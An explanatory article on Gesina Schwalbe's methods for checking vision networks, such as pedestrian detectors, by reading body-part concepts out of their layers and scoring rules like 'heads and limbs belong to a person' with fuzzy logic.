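# Gesina Schwalbe's work on checking perception networks with concept embeddings and fuzzy logic rules

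## Why a rule about people cannot be checked directly on a vision network

Gesina Schwalbe is a computer scientist at Ulm University who works on explaining and testing neural networks, the learned programs behind most image recognition. With Christian Wirth of the car supplier Continental and Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, she developed a way to test whether a trained vision network respects rules that a person can put into words. Their usual example is "Heads and limbs belong to a person". They add small models that detect concepts such as "arm" from the network's internal numbers, then use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, to turn the rule into a score for each pixel or image.

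Schwalbe did the core of this work as a doctoral researcher at Continental, supervised by Schmid, and defended her thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), that October. In 2024 she moved to the University of Lübeck, where she founded a federally funded group on "correctable" AI. The group's web page, *Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI)*, still includes "A head belongs to a person" as an example. Since April 2026 she has been a junior professor of explainable AI at Ulm University. The post is tenure-track, according to her speaker biography in *Summer School 2026* (2026), the programme of KEMAI, a research training group on medical AI. Such posts at Ulm usually run for six years, and the university offers a permanent chair after a positive evaluation.

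The rule matters for systems like a pedestrian detector that can trigger a car's emergency brake. If the detector misses someone, the car may hit them, and if it reports a person who isn't there, the car brakes for nothing and the driver behind may run into it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the camera captures only an arm and a leg. If the detector's inner layers respond to the limbs but its output contains no person, it has broken the rule. Catching that contradiction would expose the missed pedestrian without anyone telling the car where the pedestrian is. But an ordinary detector has no output for "arm", so the rule cannot be checked directly from its outputs.

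### Pixels, boxes and the layers between

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer slides every filter across its input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with 256 filters therefore produces a vector of 256 numbers at every grid position. This grid of vectors is the layer's activation map and the next layer's input. The grids usually get coarser with depth, so one position in a late layer covers a large patch of the photograph. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from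 the labels that people gave the training images.

An object detector is a network that outputs a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1.

To test a detector against the rule, one has to write the rule in a form that a computer can evaluate. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, write it for a single pixel position p:

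IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

The arrow means "if … then". Both terms are predicates, which are functions that return true or false. IsBodyPart(p) is true if p lies on an arm, a leg, an eye or some other listed part. IsPartOfAPerson(p) is true if some pixel close to p lies on a person. The rule fails only when p lies on a body part and no pixel close to p lies on a person.

The person half of the rule is easy to fill in, since every pixel inside a "person" box can count as person, but the network provides no direct equivalent for body parts. The input consists of colour values, and no one can write a formula over colour values that picks out arms. The output covers few classes, because each additional class requires more labelling, and body parts are seldom among them. The layers in between contain a lot of information, but training doesn't attach words to it. An engineer can't simply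 look for "the arm filter" either, because, as Schwalbe notes in the thesis, a single unit usually helps encode several things.

An arm is hard to define in pixels, for the reason Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give for stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The definition would have to capture every position, shape and orientation a stop sign can have in an image, and anyone who had such a definition could program the recogniser directly, without any learning.

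The rule cannot be checked directly because predicates for concepts outside the detector's class list are missing. In this literature, a concept is something that a person can name and mark in images. Schwalbe includes scenes, objects, object parts, and attributes like texture or colour.

### What "verification" means here

Schwalbe and her co-authors call their test "verification", a word that many computer scientists reserve for proof. In formal verification, a solver proves that a property holds for all inputs in some set, including images that nobody has taken. A typical property is robustness around a given image x*, which requires the network to give the same class to x* and to every image that differs from it by at most ε. This property refers only to inputs and outputs, so it can be stated without concepts such as arms. Xie and colleagues contrast such proofs with statistical testing,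 which covers a finite number of inputs.

Schwalbe and two colleagues test the rule on a collection of images, or on camera frames during operation, and compute a score. A high average score does not guarantee that the rule will hold on the next frame. They accept that their approach has the limits of all data-based testing, above all that the test images may not represent conditions on the road. They also acknowledge that a broken rule does not necessarily mean a detector error, since a shop-window dummy has arms but is not a person.

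Once the predicates exist, nobody has to label further images, because the rule compares two things that come from the same network. Developers can use the rule to find odd images to inspect or to compare detectors, and a car could use it as a monitor that raises an alarm during the drive.

### The safety case

The demand for such tests comes from how the car industry argues for safety. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, first published in 2011, a manufacturer can present a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by documented evidence, that the risk of harm is low enough. The evidence may be a strict development process, a design with redundancy, test results, manual inspection or formal proof.

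In the thesis, Schwalbe finds that most of these kinds of evidence are hard to obtain for neural networks. A test supports a claim about untested inputs only if similar inputs lead to similar behaviour, but a change too small for a human to notice can flip a neural network's output. An inspector can read source code but learns little from a network's weights. Retraining a network to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers have to verify the entire network again. IEC 61508, the more general standard that ISO 26262 adapts, recommends against any AI-based function in safety-critical applications.

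Schwalbe did part of her doctoral work in KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a project funded by the German economics ministry to work towards a provable safety argument for perception networks in automated driving. Its main example was a pedestrian detector used for braking. The design placed a monitor next to the detection network and added a final voting step to decide whether to brake. A check on heads and limbs is a natural candidate for that monitor.

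Schwalbe proposed a way to supply the missing concepts before fuzzy logic was part of the plan. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2019), a sketch of the thesis project, Schwalbe and Schmid suggest that engineers "identify or enforce" human-interpretable concepts as intermediate outputs of a network. Engineers could then state requirements in terms of these concepts, and could also split the network at the same points into smaller modules that are easier to assess.

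A year later, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, made a workflow of it:

1. Choose the concepts and relations that matter for the task, for example from the catalogues behind synthetic-image generators.
2. Build a formal language from them.
3. Write rules in that language, such as "pedestrians usually don't fly" or a demand that detection must not depend on the colour of clothing.
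4. Let a solver check the rules.
5. Retrain the network where it fails.

Schwalbe and Schels tested only the vocabulary in their experiment. They took a small classifier for 15 kinds of German traffic sign, which was 98.2% accurate, and tried to locate the digits of speed-limit signs from the activation map of its third convolutional layer. For the digit 3, the best training setup reached an overlap of 0.47 between predicted and true digit areas, where 1 is a perfect match, and several others stayed below 0.1. They checked no rule and ran no solver, so in 2020 the workflow was mostly a plan. By 2022 they had replaced the solver with a score on actual images.

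### Where the missing concepts can come from

The most obvious remedy is to make body parts an output of the detector from the start, so that developers can also train it to follow the rule. Michelangelo Diligenti and colleagues suggested writing rules in fuzzy logic and including them in the loss, so that training pushes the network towards outputs that satisfy them. Schwalbe and colleagues credit this approach with significant performance gains. But a rule can be included in the loss only if the network outputs every concept in it. The rule about limbs would require arm labels and arm outputs before training begins, which does not help an engineer who receives a finished detector. In the position paper *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), Schwalbe and her doctoral student Raik Dankworth add that developers may not know all the rules at training time, since specifications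 have gaps and networks later move to new settings. Training on a rule is also no evidence that the network obeys it on new images, so somebody still has to check.

Xie and colleagues leave the network under test alone and train a second one for the missing concept, which they call a specification network. With a driving network f and a stop-sign recogniser g, the requirement becomes: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate". A solver can translate both networks into one long formula and search for an input that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds for every possible input. This is proof in the strict sense, but on a miniature scale. Xie and colleagues worked with handwritten digits and ten classes of traffic sign, shrank the sign images to 16 × 16 pixels, and used networks with at most three hidden layers of at most 35 neurons. One requirement was that the tested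 network must output class c whenever the specification network recognises c. All the traffic-sign networks passed. The digit networks failed in every case that the solver finished. (Scale was not the aim; they wanted to show that existing solvers can handle the combination.)

Such a proof is only as reliable as g. Where g overlooks a stop sign, the requirement holds whatever f does, so the proof can miss an error in f. For the rule about limbs, a separate arm recogniser would also test whether the person detector agrees with another model, not whether the detector's own layers register the arm. Using separate networks does have an advantage if they learn from different data, as Xie and colleagues advise, because they are then less likely to share systematic errors.

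In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues take the concepts from language. They use CLIP, a model that maps images and sentences to vectors in a common space, where a photograph lies close to captions that fit it. To get a direction for "metallic", they average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", which requires no labelled images. They then fit a linear map with an offset from the tested network's vectors to CLIP's, so that they can use CLIP's concept directions for the tested network. In their specification language, Con-spec, a rule compares how strongly an image matches two concepts. "Wheels > ears" is true of an image if its vector lies closer in direction to "wheels" than to "ears", and a typical specification requires this whenever the network predicts "truck".

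Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, an image classifier, on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. They derived 522 comparisons from the labels, such as that a truck should score higher for wheels than for ears. Most comparisons for trucks held on a large share of the test images, except those involving the attribute "text". They also used a solver to check whether any vector in a given region of the network's internal space would be classified as a truck but score higher for ears than for wheels. If the solver finds none, the requirement holds throughout the region. They report that "properties hold only in small regions". Tighter regions around the data gave smaller violations, but the regions for trucks and cars that satisfied every requirement each contained a single point.

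Dankworth and Schwalbe object that similarity in language is an imprecise proxy for visual similarity. Words can be ambiguous, and terms with close meanings, such as "circle" and "octagon", may be hard to tell apart in CLIP's space, even though the difference decides whether a sign is a stop sign. They also point out that the approach examines only one layer, while simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), the full study that grew out of the position paper, repeats both points. The objection about language is plausible for fine distinctions of shape, but neither paper counts how often CLIP confuses such terms. For concepts as far apart as wheels and wings, the test-image results of Mangal and colleagues suggest that the imprecision causes few problems. For heads and limbs, I expect a simpler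 limitation to matter more.

Con-spec scores an image as a whole, so it can express that a photograph contains an arm, but not that a person is missing where the arm is.

Schwalbe chooses to read the concepts out of the finished detector. For each concept, she trains a small linear classifier on the detector's activation maps to mark the positions where the concept appears. Activation maps keep the layout of the photograph, so the classifier can locate an arm, as the rule requires. The detector's weights are frozen, so this training doesn't change the detector under test, and engineers can add a concept whenever a new rule needs one. Schwalbe also wants the added models to be linear because a complicated model could itself produce faulty audit results.

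This approach requires somebody to label arms, which Mangal and colleagues set out to avoid. They also warn that a network may entangle its concepts so thoroughly that no single direction represents "arm". Another weakness is that both halves of the rule come from one network. If the pedestrian's arm leaves no usable trace in the activation maps, the added classifier finds no body part, and the rule counts as satisfied even though the detector misses the pedestrian.

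## Reading body parts out of a network and testing for size invariance

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) introduced the kind of classifier that finds arms in a frozen network's activation maps in *Net2Vec*. They trained one for each of 682 concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that a weighted combination of filters usually locates a concept better than the best single filter does. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) adapted the method to body parts and larger networks, then used it to check whether a network represents a distant person's arm in the same way as a nearby person's. If it doesn't, a check on heads and limbs could work at one distance and fail at another.

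### From activation map to mask

VGG16, an image classifier with a simple layout, makes a convenient example. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, its last convolutional layer outputs a grid of 14 × 14 positions, with a vector of 512 numbers at each. A concept model for "arm" in this layer consists of 512 weights and an offset, the bias. It turns the activation map into a mask in four steps:

1. At each position, it multiplies the 512 activations by the weights, adds up the products and adds the bias. Each result depends on a single grid position, so this is a 1×1 convolution.
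2. It enlarges the grid of results to the size of the photograph by bilinear upscaling, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest results.
3. It passes every value z through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
4. For a yes-or-no mask, it counts every pixel above 0.5 as "arm".

Training changes only these 513 numbers. The 512 weights form the concept embedding, the direction in which an activation vector has to move to score higher as "arm". Researchers compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fong and Vedaldi found that the nearest neighbour of "dog" in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was "cat", with a similarity of 0.81.

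The classifier has to be simple, or its success wouldn't show that the network itself represents body parts. A photograph contains enough information to find an arm, so a powerful enough classifier could find arms even if the network passed its input through unchanged. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for allowing only a linear model.

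The usual score for a concept model is the set IoU, short for intersection over union. If Mᵢ is the true mask for image i and Pᵢ the predicted one, then

set IoU = Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∪ Pᵢ|

where the bars stand for the number of pixels. A useless model that marks every pixel as "arm" still scores more than 0, because the intersection is then the whole arm and the union is the whole image. If arms cover 4% of the pixels, it scores 0.04.

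### Making Net2Vec work for small parts

On object parts, the original Net2Vec averaged less than 0.05, and Schwalbe got the same result when she repeated the experiment. The concept models were therefore doing no better than an all-positive mask can. Fong and Vedaldi had themselves noted that training was unstable for objects that cover less than 1% of the image. Schwalbe changed most of the training settings:

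| Setting | Original Net2Vec | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Only the highest 0.5% per filter count | All count |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, weighted by concept size | Dice (a Tversky loss) |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | At most 5 |

Schwalbe dropped the threshold on activations because it needed too much memory. Finding the highest 0.5% means holding the activations of the entire dataset in memory at once, which is infeasible for a large network. Leaving the step out made no difference to the test scores.

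The loss had a similar practical problem. Most pixels don't show an arm, so a model that never marks anything is right almost everywhere. Net2Vec counteracts this with weights, but computing them takes an expensive extra pass through the data. The Dice loss needs no weights. For a true mask M and a predicted mask P with values between 0 and 1, it is

Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ M·P / (Σ M + Σ P)

with the sums running over all pixels of an image. Correctly leaving background unmarked earns nothing here. With arms on 4% of the pixels, marking nothing gives the worst possible loss of 1, and marking everything gives 0.92, so neither shortcut pays.

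The original loss may have had another fault. The formula in the Net2Vec paper lacks the logarithm of a true cross-entropy. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) point out in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that without the logarithm, training loses the convexity that keeps it from getting stuck in a poor solution.

Schwalbe picked the optimiser first, then batch size and learning rate, then the loss, testing each choice on AlexNet and VGG16. The final combination clearly works better than the original, but a search in this order can't tell how much each change contributes. (In 2022 she and her co-authors changed the loss again and added calibration, since a rule needs trustworthy degrees of truth.)

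The scores are still far from 1. In the thesis, Schwalbe reports a set IoU of 0.42 for legs, 0.35 for eyes and 0.28 for noses in a late layer of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. In an early layer, all three were at 0.12 or below. She also found that small parts such as eyes and wrists tend to be clearest in earlier layers than arms and legs are, and suggests that a concept's size helps determine where the network encodes it. This is slightly at odds with size invariance, since a distant leg can be as small in the image as a close eye.

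### Limbs at three distances

To test for size invariance, Schwalbe needed thousands of images with labelled body parts and a known body size. MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, has neither, but annotators marked keypoints such as shoulders, elbows, wrists and eyes on many of the people in it. She used these to draw the masks, with lines along the arms and legs and dots at the eyes, wrists (for the hands) and ankles (for the feet). The lines and dots are 2.5% as wide as the person is tall, or 2.5% of the image height if she couldn't estimate the person's height.

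A bounding box doesn't give the height of someone who is sitting down or standing behind a table, so she worked it out mainly from the distances between keypoints. Drawing manuals, teaching material on arm span and archaeologists' formulas for single bones all relate a true length l to body height h by an equation of the form h = s·l + c, in metres. In a photograph the number of pixels per metre is unknown. She therefore assumed a real height of 1.7 metres, which turns the equation into

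height in pixels = s × (length in pixels) / (1 − c/1.7)

Limbs that point towards the camera look too short, so she kept the largest of the available estimates. This worked for about 46% of the annotated people. The others had either no keypoints, which is normal for very small figures and crowds, or only unconnected ones.

She sorted the figures by height relative to the image: "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71), "close" (0.71 to 1.33) and "very close" (1.33 to 2.5). The experiments used the first three categories, which each had more than 10,000 training and 300 test annotations for every body part.

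The networks were AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also outlines each object it finds. For each network, layer and body part, Schwalbe trained a general concept model on people of all sizes and tested it on each size separately. The scores differed between sizes, but no more than she expected given how set IoU penalises errors on small objects, and she saw no bias towards one size.

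For AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained concept models on body parts of a single size. If a network encoded distant arms differently from closer ones, a model trained only on distant arms should find them better than the general model. It didn't, and training on one size sometimes made the results worse. In the best layers, the size-specific embeddings had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 to the general one, and the "far" embedding deviated most.

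Schwalbe used least squares to fit a weighted sum of the three size-specific embeddings to the general one, but the similarity never exceeded 0.95. In the thesis, Schwalbe offers two possible reasons for the imperfect match: the three sizes don't cover all the training data, and a more varied training set may let the model pick up more information.

She also tried kernels larger than 1×1, sized to cover a whole leg or hand, in case a single grid position carries only texture. The larger kernels helped somewhat but rarely changed which layer performed best, so she judged them unnecessary.

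A separate check compared the body parts with each other. No pair had a negative similarity, the eye differed most from the rest, and the closest pairs were hand with arm and foot with leg. Schwalbe takes this as a sign that the networks' internal order matches human meaning. Part of this pattern probably comes from the labels, though, because the line for an arm ends at the wrist, where the dot for the hand sits, so the two concept models share some positive examples.

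### How far the invariance goes

Schwalbe concludes that the representation of body parts is "mostly size invariant". The best support is the comparison between general and size-specific models, because both are tested on the same images with the same penalty for small objects. But that comparison covers only the two image classifiers. For Mask R-CNN, the one object detector in the study, the conclusion is based on the general models' scores by size, which are harder to interpret.

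Both the metric and a real weakness at a distance would lower the score for "far", which makes them hard to tell apart. If a predicted line has the right shape but lies one pixel to the side, the IoU is 0.82 for a line ten pixels wide and 0.33 for a line two pixels wide. In the images for VGG16, the arms of the smallest figures are lines about one pixel wide, while one position of the last layer covers 16 × 16 pixels. Low scores are inevitable there, but Schwalbe doesn't calculate how low they should be. Shrinking the true masks to the grid, enlarging them again and scoring the result would give an estimate.

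Schwalbe excluded figures shorter than a fifth of the image from the test. For a camera with a square image and a 40-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall falls below that limit beyond about 12 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers this distance in less than a second, so the untested distances are the ones that matter most for emergency braking.

Even if one direction works for all sizes, this shows only that "arm" can be read out of the network. The detector may not use that direction to detect people. Schwalbe has one indirect argument that it does. She compared two detectors of the same design, one trained on rendered street scenes and one on real ones, and reports that the better detector also had the better concept scores, by a similar factor of about 1.5. However, in her table the detector trained on rendered scenes has the higher concept scores, while according to the caption the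 other one is better at detection. Either a label is wrong or the better detector had the lower concept scores, and two detectors would be weak evidence in any case.

Finding out whether a network uses something requires interfering with it. Longon (2025) did this for size in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. ResNet18's layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. Longon found filters where the input responds to a small version of a pattern and the output to a larger version, so their sum responds to both. About 18% of the filters in two of the middle blocks met the criteria.

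Longon then replaced the activations of these filters with their averages and measured accuracy on enlarged images. Accuracy fell slightly but consistently more than when random filters were treated the same way, even after accounting for the difference on normal-sized images. This gives some support to Schwalbe's guess that networks merge information from different sizes early. However, AlexNet and VGG16 have no such additions, so among her networks the mechanism could operate only in Mask R-CNN, for which she trained no size-specific models.

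### Size can remain readable

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*. They wanted to reuse networks for medical images, where the size of a cell nucleus matters. They used photographs that each showed a single albatross, kite (the bird) or racing car, and averaged each filter's activations over the whole grid. They then used linear regression to predict from these averages what share of the image the object's bounding box covers. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean.

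For albatrosses in the classifier InceptionV3, R² rose to 0.84 in a late-middle layer, then fell to 0.54 in the last convolutional block and −0.12 just before the final output. Graziani and colleagues conclude that the network retains size information through most of its layers and becomes invariant to size only at the end.

The two findings are compatible. A concept model that gave 1 at every position on a bird and 0 elsewhere, however large the bird, would be perfectly size invariant. Yet its average over the grid would be the share of the image that the bird covers, which is close to what Graziani and colleagues predict. A size-invariant "bird" direction would thus help make size readable.

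Coverage is probably not the whole explanation. In *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020) trained a regression on albatrosses alone. Its R² was 0.84 for new albatrosses, 0.75 for kites and 0.56 for racing cars. The researchers infer that some filters encode size for any object, since birds and cars activate different filters. This is also compatible with Schwalbe's result if the direction for size is roughly at right angles to the direction for "arm". In her thesis, Schwalbe lists checking this angle as a possible test, but in the size study she preferred comparisons that need no embedding for size.

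Schwalbe's results support the claim that one linear classifier finds a body part about as well as specialised ones at three moderate to large sizes, which is narrower than claiming that the representation is size invariant.

Schwalbe also wrongly describes her study as the first evaluation of size invariance inside convolutional networks. Andrearczyk and colleagues presented a paper on it in late summer 2020, and Graziani and colleagues published one in April 2021, after a workshop version in October 2020. Schwalbe's preprint followed in May 2021 and cites neither paper. Her study added a focus on body parts and on individual positions in the image.

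The similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is substantial, because unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. It is also higher than the 0.41 that Andrearczyk and colleagues found between the vectors from two ordinary regressions for size, trained on the same class of bird. Comparing "far" with "close" is a fairer test than comparing either with the general embedding, whose training data include both. Schwalbe reports that the "far" and "close" embeddings were consistently the least alike, though still similar.

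Later work by her collaborators complicates the idea that a single direction represents a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each image and then grouped the embeddings by similarity. In several networks, "car" split into near, mid-distance and distant cars. A general embedding averages over such groups and can work tolerably for all of them, so the groups may exist even when it succeeds. They may partly reflect the cars' surroundings, because each embedding separates a car only from the background in its own image, and distant cars tend to have different backgrounds from close ones.

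### Backgrounds

If surroundings influence an embedding, a concept model might find people less reliably in the scenes that matter for driving. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this in 2025 with seven networks and more than 50 concepts. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of other scenes, patchworks of several scenes, or AI-generated images. For the main test, they used background photographs from ten groups of scenes and compared the IoU on each group with the IoU on arbitrary backgrounds.

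They call the results for roads alarming. For "street sign", the IoU on road backgrounds was 9.7% lower with Net2Vec embeddings and 5.3% lower with averages of single-image embeddings. But for "person", it was 2.3% lower with the first method and 1.9% higher with the second. With only 20 test photographs for "person" and no error bars in the table, changes this small could easily be noise. Machinery backgrounds lowered the IoU for "person" much more, by 7% to 11%.

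Pasted scenes also do not fully represent real ones. "Person" scored 6% to 15% lower in the original photographs than on arbitrary new backgrounds, so a pasted figure may be easier to separate from its surroundings than one in its original photograph.

The group then trained concept models on the altered images. These models did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs, and a single altered version per image was enough. "Person" was among the concepts that improved most, which suggests that its concept model had learned to rely on background from the ordinary training images after all. If a weakness persists after training on altered images, it probably lies in the network itself rather than in the concept model.

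The concepts in this study are whole objects such as cows, buses and people, not body parts. For an arm, the most important background is usually the rest of the person, which doesn't change when the street behind them is replaced. A concept model that partly relies on the surrounding body could miss the arm in the same images where the detector misses the person, and the rule would then fail to flag the error.

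## Turning a rule into a score with fuzzy logic

The detector and the concept models both return numbers between 0 and 1, and the rule has to combine them. In their 2022 paper, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid calculate with these numbers as degrees of truth. The simplest alternative is to count everything from 0.5 upwards as true and the rest as false, then apply ordinary logic, but a person box with a confidence of 0.49 would then count the same as no box at all.

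### Filling in the two halves

The rule for a pixel p is IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p). To compute IsBodyPart(p), Schwalbe and her co-authors train concept models for the eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. They enlarge the resulting masks to the size of the image, so that every pixel has five values, one for each body part, and then combine these values with OR.

For the right half of the rule, they turn the detector's person boxes into a mask. Every pixel inside a box receives the box's confidence, and pixels outside all boxes receive 0. Where boxes overlap, OR combines their confidences. The mask is crude because the whole box counts as person, including the background in its corners. It can also hide missed people in groups. If the detector finds an adult but misses the child standing in front, the child's limbs lie inside the adult's box, so the rule still holds.

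For the moment, leave nearby pixels aside and assume that IsPartOfAPerson(p) is simply the person value at p.

### One pixel in four logics

Fuzzy logic replaces AND, OR and NOT with functions of numbers. NOT a is 1 − a. A fuzzy AND, or t-norm, must return a when its inputs are a and 1. Its output must not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, and must not fall when an input rises. Many functions meet these conditions, and Schwalbe and her co-authors chose three from which one can construct every continuous t-norm. They added ordinary Boolean logic with a threshold t as a baseline.

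| Logic | a AND b | a OR b | S-implication | R-implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − a + b | same as the S-implication |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Boolean | a ≥ t and b ≥ t | a ≥ t or b ≥ t | a < t or b ≥ t | a < t or b ≥ t |

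The two implications generalise "if a then b" in different ways. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) sets out both for a large collection of logics. The S-implication copies the classical definition, "not a, or b". The R-implication is defined from the fuzzy AND, as the largest x for which "a AND x" is no truer than b. In Product logic, that is the largest x with ax ≤ b, which is b/a, capped at 1.

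Suppose that at some pixel the concept models return 0.6 for arm, 0.5 for wrist and 0 for the other parts, while the person mask has a value of only 0.1. With the S-implication, the rule's truth is:

| Logic | IsBodyPart | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.28 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1.1) = 1 | 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Gödel | max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6 | max(0.4, 0.1) = 0.4 |
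| Boolean, t = 0.5 | true | 0 |

All four values are below 0.5, so every logic indicates a problem here. If arm and wrist both drop to 0.49, the Boolean result jumps from 0 to 1 because no body part reaches the threshold any more. Product rises only to 0.33 and Łukasiewicz to 0.12, while Gödel moves to 0.51.

The choice of OR matters because fuzzy logic was made for vague words such as "tall", where a statement can be partly true. But a pixel either lies on an arm or doesn't, so 0.6 expresses how sure the model is. If one reads the values as probabilities, the chance of "arm or wrist" depends on how the two overlap. Gödel's 0.6 is right if every wrist pixel is also an arm pixel, and Product's 0.8 is right if the two are independent. Łukasiewicz's 1 is the upper limit, reached when they overlap as little as possible. Gödel's OR fits "arm or wrist" and "leg or ankle" best because the labels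 place the wrist inside the arm and the ankle inside the leg, so the other two count much the same evidence twice.

### False alarms on empty background

Under R-implications, "if a then a" is always completely true, an attractive property that *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) lists as the identity principle. The S-implications of Product and Gödel logic lack it. When body part and person both have the value 0.5, the Product S-implication returns 0.75 and the Gödel one returns 0.5, instead of 1.

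On real images, however, the R-implication causes more trouble. Most pixels show background, where both values are close to 0 but rarely equal. A patch of road might score 0.02 for body part and 0.01 for person. Neither is present, so the rule should hold. But the Product R-implication depends only on the ratio of the two values, so it returns 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Gödel's returns 0.01, and would return 1 if the two values were swapped. The Product S-implication gives 1 − 0.02 + 0.0002, or about 0.98, and Gödel's also gives 0.98. Łukasiewicz logic avoids the problem because its two implications are the same function, which depends on the difference between the values.

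Schwalbe and her co-authors tried to improve the R-implication by setting all body-part values below 0.005 to 0. It still produced many false alarms, which is unsurprising, since the 0.02 in the example is above this cutoff. They used the S-implication for their main experiments.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) also recommend product logic with the S-implication in *Logic Tensor Networks*, but for training networks to follow rules. Training requires functions whose slopes indicate which way to adjust the weights. Schwalbe and her co-authors only evaluate the rule, so slopes don't matter to them.

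### "All", "some" and "close by"

Scoring a whole image requires a fuzzy version of "for all pixels", and Schwalbe and her co-authors use the mean of the pixels' truth values. Joining all the pixels with a fuzzy AND would work poorly. If the rule had a truth value of 0.99 at each of 1,000 pixels, Product logic would return 0.00004 and Łukasiewicz logic would return 0. Gödel logic would return the value of the lowest-scoring pixel, however well the rule held elsewhere.

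Averaging an implication over all objects can inflate the score, because objects that don't meet the condition count as completely true. Badreddine and colleagues illustrate this with three objects. The condition applies only to the second and third, for which the statement has truth 0.7 and 0.8. The mean over these two is 0.75, but the mean of the implication over all three is 0.83. Schwalbe and her co-authors warn of the same effect and recommend averaging over the relevant subset where possible.

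But their own rule is an implication of this kind, and it holds wherever there is no body part. If limbs cover 1% of an image and the rule fails completely there, the mean over the image is still 0.99. Scores close to 1 are therefore normal, and small differences between them can matter.

For "some", they use the maximum. The classical definition of "some" as "not all not" would give the mean again, because they use the mean for "all", and a few high values barely change the mean of thousands of low ones. The maximum is also the smallest result that any fuzzy OR can produce. They consider this desirable for safety because it makes the person half of the rule harder to satisfy.

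With these definitions, the person half in full is

IsPartOfAPerson(p) = max over all pixels q of (IsPerson(q) AND CloseBy(p, q))

Concept masks come from coarse grids, so a limb's mask often spills over the edge of the person box when it is enlarged. Along that edge, the rule appears to fail even though the detector has found the person. To allow for this spill, CloseBy(p, q) is defined as exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between pixels p and q, and σ sets how quickly the value falls as d grows. The value is 0 outside a 25 × 25 pixel window around p.

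In the tested version, CloseBy is 0.8 at a distance of four pixels. (The paper gives σ as about 2.77, but the formula produces this value only when σ is about 6.) For example, a pixel might have a body-part value of 0.8 and lie four pixels outside a person box with a confidence of 0.9. Without the tolerance, the person value is 0 and the rule's truth in Product logic is 0.2. With it, the person value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the truth rises to 0.78.

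This takes more memory, because the computer has to compare each pixel with up to 625 others. Shrinking all masks to a coarse grid and keeping the maximum in each cell takes less memory, but it blurs the location of the error. Both versions improved the results somewhat, but the main experiments use neither. They count a pixel as close only to itself, as in the worked example above. Even the full version ignores the size of the person. It uses the same 12-pixel margin for a nearby pedestrian, where it is small, and for one who is 40 pixels tall, where it is roughly the width of the body.

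### From truth values to alarms

If F(p) is the truth of the rule at pixel p, the pixel monitor is

M(p) = 1 − F(p)

and it raises an alarm when M(p) reaches a threshold, by default 0.5. With the Product S-implication, this simplifies to M = a(1 − b), where a is the body-part value and b the person value. The alarm is thus strong when the network registers a body part and no person. For the worked pixel, M is 0.72 in Product logic, 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.6 in Gödel logic.

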